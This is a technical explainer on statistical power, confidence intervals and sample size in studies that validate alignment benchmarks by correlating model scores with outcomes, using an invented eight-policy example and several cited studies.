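# Statistical power and range restriction in studies that validate alignment benchmarks

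## What is being correlated when an alignment benchmark is validated?

An alignment benchmark tests whether an AI system behaves as its developers and users intend, for instance by telling the truth or declining to help with a crime. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as a dataset paired with a scoring metric. The dataset may hold several thousand prompts, and the metric turns a system's responses into a single number. That number matters to developers and regulators only if it predicts behaviour outside the test. To check whether it does, researchers score a set of AI systems on the benchmark, separately measure the behaviour it should predict, and correlate the scores with those measurements.

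A policy is a trained model whose behaviour is being studied. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where a policy chooses actions; a language model chooses text. The outcome is the behaviour measured separately from the benchmark, which psychometricians call the criterion. The panel is the set of policies in a study, and the validity correlation is the correlation between benchmark score and outcome across that panel.

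Many studies start from finished models. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) scored 23 openly available language models on four well-known tests of common sense and on eight other tasks that require unstated everyday knowledge, such as working out what a speaker is hinting at. They studied capability rather than alignment, but the data have the same layout, with one row per model containing a benchmark score and an outcome.

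Benchmarks for reward models are validated less directly. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a reward model as a language model that developers fine-tune on people's preferences between pieces of text until it can give any response a single score for quality. A second model, the policy, then writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of 1,865 prompts, most of which test whether a reward model gives its highest score to the one correct response among four. To see whether the results mattered for training, they used 17 different reward models to train policies from the same starting model, and averaged each policy's results over nine tasks. Each row of data in such a study pairs a reward model's benchmark score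 with the results of the policy it trained. Every row therefore requires at least one training run, which is a large part of why these panels are small. When Malik and colleagues instead used reward models to pick the best of 16 existing responses, which required no training, they could include 113 reward models.

### A worked example with eight policies

Suppose a benchmark contains 10,000 prompts in which a user asserts something false, and a policy's score is the percentage of prompts on which it corrects the user. The outcome is the percentage of long working sessions in which reviewers find no misleading statement by the policy about its own work. The eight policies and their numbers are invented.

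| Policy | Benchmark score (%) | Outcome (%) | Score minus mean | Outcome minus mean | Product | Benchmark rank | Outcome rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62 | 77 | −11 | −3 | 33 | 8 | 6 |
| B | 66 | 73 | −7 | −7 | 49 | 7 | 8 |
| C | 69 | 81 | −4 | 1 | −4 | 6 | 4 |
| D | 71 | 76 | −2 | −4 | 8 | 5 | 7 |
| E | 74 | 87 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| F | 77 | 80 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| G | 80 | 84 | 7 | 4 | 28 | 2 | 2 |
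| H | 85 | 82 | 12 | 2 | 24 | 1 | 3 |

The mean score is 73 and the mean outcome 80; the standard deviations are 7.6 and 4.5 percentage points.

Pearson's correlation, r, measures how closely the points follow a straight line. The products in the table add up to 145. The squared deviations add up to 400 for the scores and 144 for the outcomes, and the square roots of these sums are 20 and 12. Dividing 145 by the product of the two roots gives r = 145 / (20 × 12) = 0.60.

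Spearman's correlation applies the same calculation to the ranks. When no two policies tie, it can be computed more simply from the squared differences between each policy's two ranks. These squares add up to 30 here, so the correlation is 1 − 6 × 30 / (8 × 63) = 0.64.

Kendall's correlation compares policies in pairs. Eight policies make 28 pairs. In 20 of them, the policy with the higher benchmark score also has the better outcome, and in the other eight, such as F and C, it has the worse outcome. The correlation is the difference between these two counts divided by the number of pairs, or (20 − 8) / 28 = 0.43. Kendall's correlation is usually lower than the other two on the same data, so a Kendall correlation of 0.43 in one paper does not mean that its benchmark is weaker than one with a Pearson correlation of 0.60 in another.

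The three measures also differ in how much an extreme value affects them. If policy E had an outcome of 97 instead of 87, no rank would change, so Spearman and Kendall would stay the same. Pearson would drop to 0.40, because E would lie much further from any straight line through the other policies.

### What a correlation is worth in a choice between two policies

Most people who consult a benchmark want to choose something, and a correlation is easier to judge as a success rate. Dunlap (1994), in *Generalizing the Common Language Effect Size Indicator to Bivariate Normal Correlations*, worked out the conversion. Draw two policies at random and pick the one with the higher benchmark score. If scores and outcomes follow a joint normal distribution, the chance that this policy also has the better outcome is

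1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, with the angle in radians.

The formula has a geometric explanation. Consider the difference between two policies' benchmark scores and the difference between their outcomes, each in standard units. These differences have the same correlation r as the original measurements, so the outcome difference equals r times the benchmark difference plus independent noise. A plot of the benchmark difference against the noise, also in standard units, is a round cloud. The first policy has the higher score in half of this cloud, which spans an angle of π. Within that half, the first policy also has the better outcome in a wedge with an angle of π/2 + arcsin(r). The formula is the wedge's angle divided by π, which gives the probability that the higher scorer has the better outcome.

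| Validity correlation (Pearson) | Chance that the higher scorer has the better outcome |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 67% |
| 0.6 | 70% |
| 0.8 | 80% |
| 0.9 | 86% |
| 0.95 | 90% |

*CL* (Wuensch, 2015), a page of teaching notes, repeats Dunlap's illustration that the heights of fathers and sons correlate at about 0.40, so the taller of two fathers has the taller son 63% of the time. For the eight invented policies, the formula gives 71% as the share of pairs in which the higher scorer has the better outcome, which matches the actual count of 20 out of 28. Many researchers would call this correlation strong, but picking the higher scorer of two policies is wrong about three times in ten. Picking the top scorer, H, would give an outcome of 82, compared with an average of 80 for a policy picked at random and 87 for the best policy.

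These percentages are averages over all pairs, including those with very different scores, whereas real choices are usually between policies with similar scores. Under the same assumptions, if two policies are a quarter of a standard deviation apart on the benchmark (about two points in the example), the higher scorer is better 54% of the time at a correlation of 0.5 and 59% of the time at 0.8. If they are two standard deviations apart, the figures are 79% and 97%.

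### Why the sample size is the number of policies

The invented benchmark has 10,000 items, so the 95% margin of error for each score is less than one percentage point either way. A million items would shrink it to about a tenth of a point. The correlation would still rest on eight data points, one per policy, because it measures whether policies with higher scores have better outcomes. Dropping one item from the benchmark moves a score by less than a hundredth of a point, but dropping policy B from the panel lowers the Pearson correlation from 0.60 to 0.51, and dropping E instead raises it to 0.73.

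In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (Jittham, 2026), six models made 4,800 judgments about whether hotel reviews were genuine, some of them after a user had pushed back. The calculated power to detect an effect of pressure on those six models' judgments was above 0.99. Jittham also correlated each model's initial readiness to believe a review with how often it abandoned a correct answer under pressure. That correlation was −0.16, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.85 to +0.70, which is compatible with a strong relationship in either direction. The interval is so wide because the correlation had only six data points, one per model, despite the thousands of judgments. Gevers and Daelemans accounted for this when estimating uncertainty by repeatedly resampling their 23 models with replacement, keeping the test items fixed, and recomputing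 the correlations each time.

Sampling error is the difference between the correlation in the panel and the correlation among all the policies the conclusion is about. It arises because a different set of policies would have given a different correlation. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang and Han (2026) found a correlation of −0.64 between two agent-safety benchmarks with seven models and +0.02 with 18. Power is the chance that a study detects a correlation of a given size if that correlation exists. With few policies, power is low unless the correlation is very strong. Range restriction means that the policies in the panel differ less from one another than the policies the conclusion is about, which generally weakens the correlation in the panel.

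### Three kinds of outcome

The choice of outcome measure determines what a validity correlation is evidence of. The easiest choice is another benchmark. Desai and colleagues correlated 56 benchmarks with one another across 53 models, but they note that few if any benchmarks have themselves been shown to be valid, so the outcome measure may be as faulty as the benchmark being validated. Two benchmarks can also agree for reasons unrelated to what they are meant to measure. In some cases, Desai and colleagues found closer agreement between benchmarks with the same format than between benchmarks of the same concept. Accuracy on BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, correlated more strongly with tests of reasoning than with other tests of bias.

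Even near-perfect agreement between two measures can leave it unclear what they have in common. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, ranked models by how often a judge model flagged faults in their replies in ordinary public chats. They compared this ranking with one from Petri, an Anthropic auditing tool that generates artificial conversations to draw out serious misbehaviour. Across the 11 models that appeared in both, the Spearman correlation was 0.97, and 53 of 55 pairs were in the same order. Sheahan and Carroll saw two possible explanations, and the correlation fits both equally well. Everyday chats may reveal a general safety trait that extends to high-stakes situations, or Petri's overall score may largely reflect everyday faults.

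A laboratory outcome is a behaviour that researchers care about for its own sake and measure under controlled conditions, such as the misleading statements in the eight-policy example or the task results of policies trained with different reward models. Every policy faces the same conditions, so the comparison is fair. But a laboratory outcome is still a test, with its own noise and format. Gevers and Daelemans used eight tasks with between 31 and about 200 items each, and for uniformity they scored tasks and benchmarks by the same multiple-choice method. Given what Desai and colleagues found about formats, some of the agreement between tasks and benchmarks could come from this shared method.

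Most readers of a benchmark want to know how a model will behave in deployment, which is the hardest outcome to get data on. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) reserves the term "predictive" validity for this case, but *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) applies it to any correlation between ranks inside and outside the original sample. Its main example is a competition in which public and hidden rankings correlated at 0.69 on one track and −0.13 on another. The hidden test scenarios were new to the contestants, but they did not show how models behave in deployment. The competition had 149 teams, but the two correlations were calculated from 20 and 13 entries.

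A further obstacle is that deployed behaviour depends on the software around the model and the context of use, as well as on the model itself. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) expresses this as a formula and gives a hypothetical example of two clinics that run an identical model. One clinic passes a question about a drug interaction straight to the model, while the other makes the model ask about allergies and current medication first. The outcomes differ even though the model's benchmark score is the same. A validation study therefore has to either hold the surrounding software and context fixed or treat the model and its setting together as the thing under study.

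*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, compares forecast rates of misbehaviour with the rates in actual traffic after release. To make the forecasts, the researchers took conversations from an earlier model's users, had a new model write the next reply, and counted several kinds of misbehaviour. The correlation between forecast and actual rates, on a logarithmic scale, was 0.91. Each of the 60 data points was a combination of a misbehaviour category and a deployment, and there were only three deployments. A correlation of this sort can be high simply because the faults that are common in one model tend to be common in the next. The results for GPT-5.4 fit that explanation. Averaged over all categories, the forecasts were no more accurate than assuming that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's. They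 were more accurate than that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates had changed by half or more.

The correlation relevant to choosing between policies is the one across models within a single category of misbehaviour. Sheahan and Carroll computed it for 18 categories in their study of public chats, with about 100,000 conversations per model and real usage as the outcome. The average Spearman correlation was 0.57, and each category's correlation was based on at most five models.

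## How uncertain is a correlation based on a few policies?

A confidence interval shows how far a sample's correlation could be from the true correlation, which is the correlation among all the policies of interest. If a study were repeated many times, a 95% interval, the usual choice, would contain the true correlation in about 95% of the repeats. The eight invented policies had a correlation of 0.60, and the usual method gives a 95% interval from −0.18 to 0.92, so the benchmark could predict the outcome very well or not at all.

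### Calculating the interval

The simplest method would be to take r plus or minus a margin of error. *Sample Size Requirements for Estimating Pearson, Kendall and Spearman Correlations* (Bonett and Wright, 2000) gives the standard error of Pearson's correlation, the typical size of its sampling error, as roughly (1 − r²)/√(n − 3), where n is the number of policies. For the eight policies, the standard error is 0.28. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives a range from 0.05 to 1.16, but no correlation can be above 1. The lower limit is also misleading, because it makes a correlation of zero look implausible.

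This method fails because the sampling error depends on the true correlation. If the true correlation is 0.9, a small panel can easily produce a value far below it but only one slightly above it. Around a true correlation of zero, the errors are larger and symmetrical. The statistician R. A. Fisher dealt with this by moving the calculation to a different scale:

arctanh(r) = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)]

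This function stretches the ends of the scale. It turns 0.6 into 0.69, 0.9 into 1.47 and 0.99 into 2.65. Its slope at r is 1/(1 − r²), which cancels the factor (1 − r²) in the standard error. On the new scale the standard error is therefore about 1/√(n − 3), whatever the true correlation. The interval is symmetrical on that scale, and the inverse function, tanh, converts its limits back into correlations:

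tanh[arctanh(r) ± 1.96 · c/√(n − b)]

For Pearson's correlation, b is 3 and c is 1. In the example, r is 0.604 before rounding, which becomes 0.700 on the new scale. The margin is 1.96/√5, or 0.877, so the limits are −0.177 and 1.576. Applying tanh converts them back to correlations of −0.18 and 0.92.

Bonett and Wright use the same formula for rank correlations, with different constants.

| Correlation | Value for the eight policies | b | c² | arctanh of the value | Margin | 95% interval |
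|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson | 0.60 | 3 | 1 | 0.700 | 0.877 | −0.18 to 0.92 |
| Spearman | 0.64 | 3 | 1 + r²/2 = 1.21 | 0.763 | 0.963 | −0.20 to 0.94 |
| Kendall | 0.43 | 4 | 0.437 | 0.458 | 0.648 | −0.19 to 0.80 |

Kendall's correlation generally takes values closer to zero than the other coefficients, so having the narrowest interval does not make it more precise. The limits of its interval are easy to interpret as success rates. At a Kendall correlation of −0.19, the higher scorer has the better outcome in 41% of pairs, and at 0.80 it does in 90%. The data from the eight policies cannot distinguish a benchmark with a 41% success rate from one with a 90% success rate.

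The constants assume that scores and outcomes follow a joint normal distribution. For the rank correlations, they need only do so after some rescaling that preserves the order of the values on each scale. Bonett and Wright tested their Spearman constant on 20,000 simulated samples for each combination of correlation and sample size. With a true correlation of 0.9 and 20 observations, the smallest size they simulated, their interval contained the true value 95.1% of the time, compared with 92.4% for an older formula. They cite a finding that the formula for Kendall's correlation works reasonably well above 10 observations, and advice from 1938 to use the one for Pearson's only with 25 or more.

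A panel of eight is below all of these limits. If the data are normal, the advice for Pearson's correlation is cautious, because the main remaining error is a small upward bias of about r/(2(n − 1)) on the transformed scale. In the example, this bias is 0.04, compared with a standard error of 0.45. Non-normal data are a bigger problem. Bonett and Wright cite work showing that heavy tails (occasional extreme values) can seriously distort the sampling error of Pearson's correlation when the true correlation is not zero. One unusually bad model in a panel is enough to raise this concern, and eight data points are too few to check for heavy tails.

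### Two correlations from a 149-team competition

*Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) describes the competition with 149 teams and very different results on its two tracks, which illustrates what these intervals mean in practice. Teams built AI agents for industrial maintenance tasks, such as diagnosing faults in chillers. All entries used the same language model, Llama-3-70B. On the planning track, teams could change the prompts and code that produce a plan. On the execution track, they could change the code that carries out a plan. The organisers scored entries on 11 public scenarios, then ran each team's best public entry on 11 hidden scenarios involving unfamiliar equipment.

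The Spearman correlation between public and hidden scores on the execution track is −0.13 with 13 entries, and its confidence interval runs from −0.64 to 0.46. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel and colleagues) reports −0.64 to 0.45 as a bootstrap interval, although Fisher's formula without the Spearman constant gives exactly those limits. The paper treats the result as "suggestive only". The competition report is less careful and concludes that public execution scores "carry no signal about hidden performance". A correlation of 0.46 would be a useful signal, since the entry with the higher public score would also score higher on the hidden scenarios in about two-thirds of pairs. The data are compatible with a correlation that high, and also with a strong tendency for entries with higher public scores to do worse on the hidden scenarios.

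The planning track's correlation of 0.69 comes from 20 entries. Fisher's plain formula gives it a confidence interval of 0.36 to 0.87, and the Spearman constant widens this to 0.31 to 0.88. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* proposes that at a correlation of 0.85, rankings would carry over well enough to make its concern about leaderboards moot. The execution data rule out a correlation that high, even with 13 entries, but the planning data do not.

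There is evidence that the two tracks' true correlations differ, even though their intervals overlap. On the transformed scale the correlations are 0.98 apart, with a standard error of 0.42. If the true correlations were equal, a difference at least this large would occur about 2% of the time (a p-value of about 0.02). This calculation treats the tracks as independent, which is only roughly true because 11 teams had ranked entries on both.

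Several features of the competition make even these intervals too optimistic. Each scenario was worth nine points and was either passed or failed, so the 13 execution entries had only five distinct public scores and the 20 planning entries only eight. The formulas assume no ties. The organisers also chose each team's best public result from up to 50 attempts, so that result is partly luck. The average planning score fell by 11 points on the hidden scenarios.

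The numbers of entries are also in some doubt. An appendix to the competition report gives the planning correlation as 0.62 with a p-value of 0.04. With 20 entries, the p-value would be about 0.004. The reported value fits the 11 teams ranked on both tracks. With 11 entries, the interval around 0.62 runs from −0.03 to 0.90.

### Permutation tests

A permutation test avoids the assumption of normality by testing only whether a correlation this strong could have arisen if scores and outcomes were unrelated. If they were unrelated, every way of matching the scores to the outcomes would have been equally likely. The test calculates the correlation for every possible matching, and the p-value is the share of matchings whose correlation is at least as far from zero as the observed one.

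Two rankings of four policies can line up in 24 ways. One is perfect agreement and one is perfect reversal, so even a perfect correlation has a two-sided p-value of 2/24, or 0.083, and no result from four policies can reach the usual threshold of 0.05. With five policies there are 120 ways, and a perfect correlation has a p-value of 0.017. But if two neighbouring policies swap places, the Spearman correlation falls to 0.9 and the p-value rises to 0.083. Sheahan and Carroll had at most five models in each category of misbehaviour, so within a category only a perfect or perfectly reversed ranking could have been statistically significant. Their average over 18 categories is more informative than the correlation in any one of them.

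The eight invented policies allow 40,320 matchings. In 3,606 of these, at least 20 of the 28 pairs agree, which is the number that agree in the original data. In another 3,606, at least 20 disagree. The p-value for Kendall's correlation is therefore 7,212/40,320, or 0.18. For Spearman's correlation it is 0.10. Larger panels have too many matchings to check them all, so researchers use a random sample of several thousand.

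Permutation tests handle ties without adjustment, because every matching contains the same tied values. However, they only test for a correlation of zero. With 20 policies, a Spearman correlation of 0.45 has a p-value of about 0.05, yet a benchmark with that correlation would pick the worse of two policies about a third of the time. A small p-value is evidence of some relationship, but a reader needs an interval to judge whether the relationship is strong enough to be useful.

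### Resampling policies, test items or both

Gevers and Daelemans resampled their 23 models using a method called the bootstrap. Each new sample is as large as the original but is drawn with replacement, so some observations appear several times and others not at all. The most common version, the percentile bootstrap, recalculates the correlation in each of several thousand samples and uses the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval.

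Researchers can resample the policies or the test items in a validation study, because every score is an average over items. The choice determines which source of uncertainty the confidence interval measures.

- **Policies only.** The interval describes how the correlation would vary with other policies of the same kind on the same items. Gevers and Daelemans took this approach.
- **Items only.** The interval describes how the correlation would vary for exactly the same policies if the benchmark contained other items of the same kind.
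- **Policies and items.** The interval covers new policies and new items together, which is what most users of a benchmark need.

Resampling only the items can make a correlation look far more certain than it is. In the eight-policy example, resampling the benchmark's 10,000 prompts would give an interval from roughly 0.57 to 0.64 at its widest, but the interval that accounts for uncertainty about other policies runs from −0.18 to 0.92.

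The best-known comparison of these methods comes from research on automatic summarisation. *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2021) studied automatic measures of summary quality, which researchers validate by correlating them with human ratings. The layout is the same as for an alignment benchmark, with summarisation systems as the policies, source texts as the items and human ratings as the outcome. The paper used three sets of ratings. One came from the 2008 TAC evaluation campaign, with 58 systems and 48 inputs. The other two used CNN and Daily Mail articles, with 16 and 25 systems and 100 inputs each.

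They randomly split both the systems and the inputs into halves. They used one half of each to calculate a 95% interval for the Pearson correlation between one automatic measure and the human ratings, then checked whether the interval contained the correlation in the other half. They repeated the whole procedure 1,000 times.

| Method | TAC 2008, 58 systems | CNN/Daily Mail, 16 systems | CNN/Daily Mail, 25 systems |
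|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher's formula | 72% | 87% | 85% |
| Bootstrap over systems | 76% | 81% | 80% |
| Bootstrap over inputs | 58% | 70% | 68% |
| Bootstrap over both | 82% | 98% | 94% |

If a 95% confidence interval is computed from one half of the data, it should contain the correlation measured in the other half only about 83% of the time, even if the interval is perfectly accurate. A 95% interval should contain the true correlation 95% of the time, but the other half's correlation is itself an estimate. The two halves have independent errors, so the gap between their correlations is typically √2 times as large as either error. Deutsch and colleagues used this test and concluded that resampling both systems and inputs works best, but they expected a good interval to succeed 95% of the time, which is too high a target.

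The methods rank differently when measured against 83%. Resampling both systems and inputs is almost exactly right for TAC but gives intervals that are too wide for the two smaller panels. This is probably because each system's average already contains chance effects of the particular inputs, and redrawing the inputs adds those effects again. Fisher's formula and the bootstrap over systems do well on the smaller panels. Their halves contained only 8 systems in one panel and 12 or 13 in the other, close to the size of many alignment panels.

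The bootstrap over inputs does worst by either standard. It keeps the systems fixed, so its intervals leave out the variation between sets of systems. Deutsch and colleagues infer from the low success rates that systems contribute more of the variation than inputs do. The problem would be worse for alignment benchmarks with thousands of prompts, since their item noise is even smaller. The choice of items matters a great deal when a benchmark is very short, as with the 11 scenarios in the maintenance competition. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that the usual error bars on a model's score are far too small when a test has fewer than a few hundred items. In an alignment study, the benchmark and the outcome also usually have separate items, and a bootstrap over items has to resample each set.

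On the full datasets, the bootstrap over both gave wide intervals. For ROUGE-2, a measure that counts the word pairs a summary shares with a human-written one, the 95% interval for Kendall's correlation was 0.49 to 0.74 with the 58 TAC systems and −0.09 to 0.84 with 16 systems. ROUGE-2 would put 9% of pairs of systems in the wrong order at the top of that second interval, and 54% at the bottom. Oliva, Correia and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric*, reviewed how researchers validate such measures, including newer ones that use a language model as judge. They found that studies still differ in their correlation measures, significance tests and amounts of human data, which makes the results hard to compare.

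Deutsch and colleagues also studied how to test whether one measure correlates with human ratings better than another. Their permutation test puts both measures on a common scale, randomly swaps their scores for individual summaries, and counts how often the difference in correlation is as large as the real one. To measure power, they compared a ROUGE measure with a deliberately damaged version that scored only a random part of each summary. With the 16 systems, the permutation test detected the damage more often than the other tests did. A bootstrap over both systems and documents almost never detected it when each system's scores were averaged, and neither did Williams' test, which is standard in machine translation research. A study that finds no significant difference between two benchmarks on a small panel may therefore have used a test with too little power to detect one.

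### Why bootstraps misbehave with very few policies

Bootstrapping treats the panel as if it represented the population, but four or five policies represent it poorly. A resample of eight policies contains only about five different ones on average. A resample of four contains only two different policies in 33% of cases, and the correlation is then exactly 1 or −1. In another 2%, it contains one policy four times, and the correlation is undefined. Drawing more resamples does not help, because four policies allow only 35 distinct ones.

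If four policies have the same order on the benchmark and the outcome, Spearman's correlation is 1 in every bootstrap resample that contains at least two different policies. The bootstrap interval therefore runs from 1 to 1, which implies no uncertainty, even though a permutation test on the same four policies gives a p-value of 0.083.

Duplicates also create ties, which Kiriliouk, Segers and Tsukahara (2019), in *Resampling Procedures with Empirical Beta Copulas*, point out harm rank-based methods when samples are small. In Kendall's correlation, when a resample contains the same policy twice, the two copies form a pair that neither agrees nor disagrees. With eight policies, this happens to one pair in eight on average. Unless the calculation adjusts for ties, the average correlation across resamples is therefore 7/8 of the original, or 0.38 instead of 0.43.

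Kiriliouk and colleagues propose a smoothed bootstrap that avoids duplicates. It picks a policy at random and replaces each of its two ranks with a random number near that rank, drawn from a beta distribution. After doing this n times, it ranks the new values and calculates the correlation. The smoothed distribution has a weaker Spearman correlation than the original sample, by a factor of (n − 1)/(n + 1). The reduction is 5% with 40 observations, the smallest number in their simulations of correlation intervals, and 22% with eight policies. A 22% reduction would lower the example's correlation from 0.64 to 0.50 before any sampling error.

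Percentile intervals also tend to be too narrow in small samples, as *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (2014) explains. The bootstrap standard error is too small by a factor of √((n − 1)/n), and the percentile method doesn't adjust for estimating the spread from few observations. For the mean of eight normally distributed values, these two errors make the interval about 22% too narrow, so a nominal 95% interval contains the true mean about 89% of the time. For correlations, skewness adds to these problems.

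*The Assessment of Performance of Correlation Estimates in Discrete Bivariate Distributions* (2015) compared several bootstrap methods for Spearman's correlation in simulations with count data. With 10 observations and a true correlation of 0.5 or less, the average 95% interval was more than one unit long for nearly every method, over half the range from −1 to 1. All of these methods also assume that the policies are independent draws, which is doubtful when several come from the same developer.

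### Newer intervals for rank correlations

Researchers often report a rank correlation with a p-value but no confidence interval, perhaps partly because of their software. In *Asymptotic Inference for Rank Correlations*, Pohle, Wermuth and Weiß (2025) note that the standard correlation function in R, a widely used statistics program, provides an interval only for Pearson's correlation. They cite work showing that approximations such as Bonett and Wright's are inaccurate, and they derive intervals for Spearman's and Kendall's correlations that do not require a joint normal distribution. Their method, available as an R package, also allows for ties, which earlier formulas mostly ignored.

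For Kendall's correlation without ties, the method first gives each policy a score. It counts the other policies that both measures rank in the same order relative to that policy, subtracts the number they rank in opposite orders, and divides by n. It then averages the squared differences between these scores and the overall correlation. The standard error is twice the square root of that average, divided by √n. A correlation that depends heavily on a few policies gets a large standard error.

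The method relies on large samples and can understate the uncertainty when there are only eight policies. In the example, every policy except B and E happens to have five agreements and two disagreements, so the estimated standard error is just 0.10. After Fisher's transformation, the 95% interval runs from 0.22 to 0.60. Bonett and Wright's formula gave −0.19 to 0.80 for the same data. An older formula that Kiriliouk and colleagues use as a comparison, which includes an extra term for small samples, gives 0.05 to 0.81.

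The permutation test helps to choose between them. Unrelated scores and outcomes would produce a Kendall correlation at least this strong 18% of the time, so eight policies are too few to justify an interval that starts at 0.22. Ties also make it harder to compute a reliable interval. *Copula Modeling for Data with Ties* (2016) tested a bootstrap designed to preserve ties and found its intervals for Kendall's correlation valid only with more than 100 observations or a correlation above 0.5. For a panel of about a dozen policies, an interval formula whose width depends mainly on the number of policies, used with an exact permutation test, is safer than estimating the sampling error from the panel itself.

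## How many policies are enough?

The number of policies needed depends on the study's aim. Ten can be enough to show that a strong correlation is not zero, but estimating the same correlation to within about 0.1 takes more than 50. Showing that one benchmark predicts an outcome better than another can take fewer than 20 or more than 150. These numbers assume that the panel is as varied as the policies the conclusion is about. If the policies in the panel are of similar quality, more are needed.

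### Showing that a correlation is not zero

Researchers usually aim for 80% power. On Fisher's transformed scale, a Pearson correlation has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3), and it is significant at the 5% level if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. Results scatter around the true value, and 80% of them lie above the point 0.84 standard errors below it. For 80% of studies to pass the threshold, the true correlation must therefore be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors from zero. If ρ is the true correlation, then arctanh ρ = 2.80/√(n − 3), which gives

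n = ((1.96 + 0.84)/arctanh ρ)² + 3

Rounded up, the formula gives 85 policies for a true correlation of 0.3, 30 for 0.5, 14 for 0.7 and 10 for 0.8. Other calculations agree closely. *At what sample size do correlations stabilize?* (Schönbrodt and Perugini, 2013) gives 46 for a correlation of 0.40 and 16 for 0.65, each one fewer than the formula gives. For a quick estimate, *Table of sample sizes required for tests*, from the MRC CBU, a psychology research unit in Cambridge, cites the rule 8/r², which gives 89 for 0.3 and 32 for 0.5.

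Most teams already know how many policies they can include and need to calculate the smallest correlation they can detect with that number. At 80% power, this minimum detectable correlation is tanh(2.80/√(n − 3)), where n is the number of policies.

| Policies | Smallest observed correlation that is significant | Minimum detectable correlation | Pairs in which the higher scorer is better, at that minimum |
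|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 88% |
| 9 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 80% |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 79% |
| 15 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 73% |
| 20 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 70% |
| 40 | 0.31 | 0.43 | 64% |

A panel of nine policies can reliably detect only benchmarks that pick the better policy in at least about 80% of pairs. Even a panel of 40 would have only about a 50% chance of detecting a benchmark that does so in 60% of pairs. Jittham, whose correlation had only six data points, calculates that detecting a correlation of 0.5 takes about 29 models, yet advises future studies to use at least 15–20. A study would detect that correlation only 48% of the time with 15 models and 62% of the time with 20.

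Showing that a correlation exceeds some useful level takes more policies than showing that it exceeds zero. Suppose the true correlation is 0.8 and a team wants to show that it is above 0.5. The formula then uses the difference between arctanh 0.8 and arctanh 0.5, which is 0.55, and the team needs 30 policies instead of 10.

Spearman's correlation needs more policies than the power formula for Pearson's correlation suggests. In *STAMP*, Mahbub and Biswas (2026) developed a score that predicts how well an image classifier will handle unfamiliar kinds of images, and validated it on 27 general-purpose classifiers and 44 for chest X-rays. They also simulated the power of Spearman's correlation. With a true correlation of 0.5, power was 68% with 27 models, 72% with 30 and 87% with 44, while the Pearson formula gives 77%, 81% and 94%. Interpolating between the simulated values suggests that 80%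 power would take about 37 models, compared with 30 under the Pearson formula. The difference hardly matters for strong correlations, because with a true correlation of 0.7, the simulated power was already 97% with 27 models.

Mahbub and Biswas also argue that their own results, mostly correlations above 0.84, have such high power that the simulation rules out "under-powered false positives". This reasoning is circular, because power calculated from an observed correlation only restates its p-value. A result exactly at the significance threshold always has a calculated power of about 50%, and one of their correlations, 0.31 on a pneumonia dataset with a p-value of 0.044, has a calculated power of 54%. A power calculation is informative if it starts from the smallest correlation that would matter in practice, regardless of what the study found.

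### Estimating how strong a correlation is

Schönbrodt and Perugini give the example of a correlation of 0.40 among 25 people. It is significant, but its 90% confidence interval runs from 0.07 to 0.65. To repeat the study with 80% power, a team would need 16 people if the true correlation were 0.65 and 1,599 if it were 0.07.

Bonett and Wright show how to choose a sample size that gives a 95% interval of a chosen width w. The first step uses the approximate standard error of the correlation, with the same constants b and c as in their interval formula:

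n₀ = 4c²(1 − r²)²(1.96/w)² + b

For a Pearson correlation of 0.8 and a target confidence interval width of 0.2, the first step gives 53 observations. The second step calculates the actual interval for 53 observations, which runs from 0.68 to 0.88 and is slightly wider than 0.2 before rounding. Multiplying the sample size by the square of the ratio of actual to target width gives 56.

| Correlation | Policies to detect it (Pearson, 80% power) | Policies for an interval 0.2 wide (Pearson) | Policies for an interval 0.2 wide (Spearman) |
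|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 85 | 320 | 334 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 219 | 246 |
| 0.6 | 20 | 161 | 189 |
| 0.7 | 14 | 105 | 129 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 56 | 72 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 20 | 27 |

With a Kendall correlation of 0.8, only 27 observations are needed for a confidence interval of the same width, but a Kendall correlation that high corresponds to a Pearson correlation of about 0.95. A Pearson correlation of 0.8 corresponds to a Kendall correlation of about 0.59, and for a Kendall correlation of 0.6, Bonett and Wright give 73 observations.

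Schönbrodt and Perugini instead asked how many observations it takes for a correlation to stabilize. In one of their own surveys, a correlation fell from 0.69 with 20 people to 0.26 with 274. They simulated 100,000 samples for each of several true correlations, recalculated the correlation after every new observation, and recorded the point after which it stayed within 0.1 of the true value. For a true correlation of 0.2, 80% of the samples had stabilized by 238 observations, compared with 143 for 0.5 and 65 for 0.7. Their advice that samples should approach 250 applies to personality research, where correlations are typically about 0.2.

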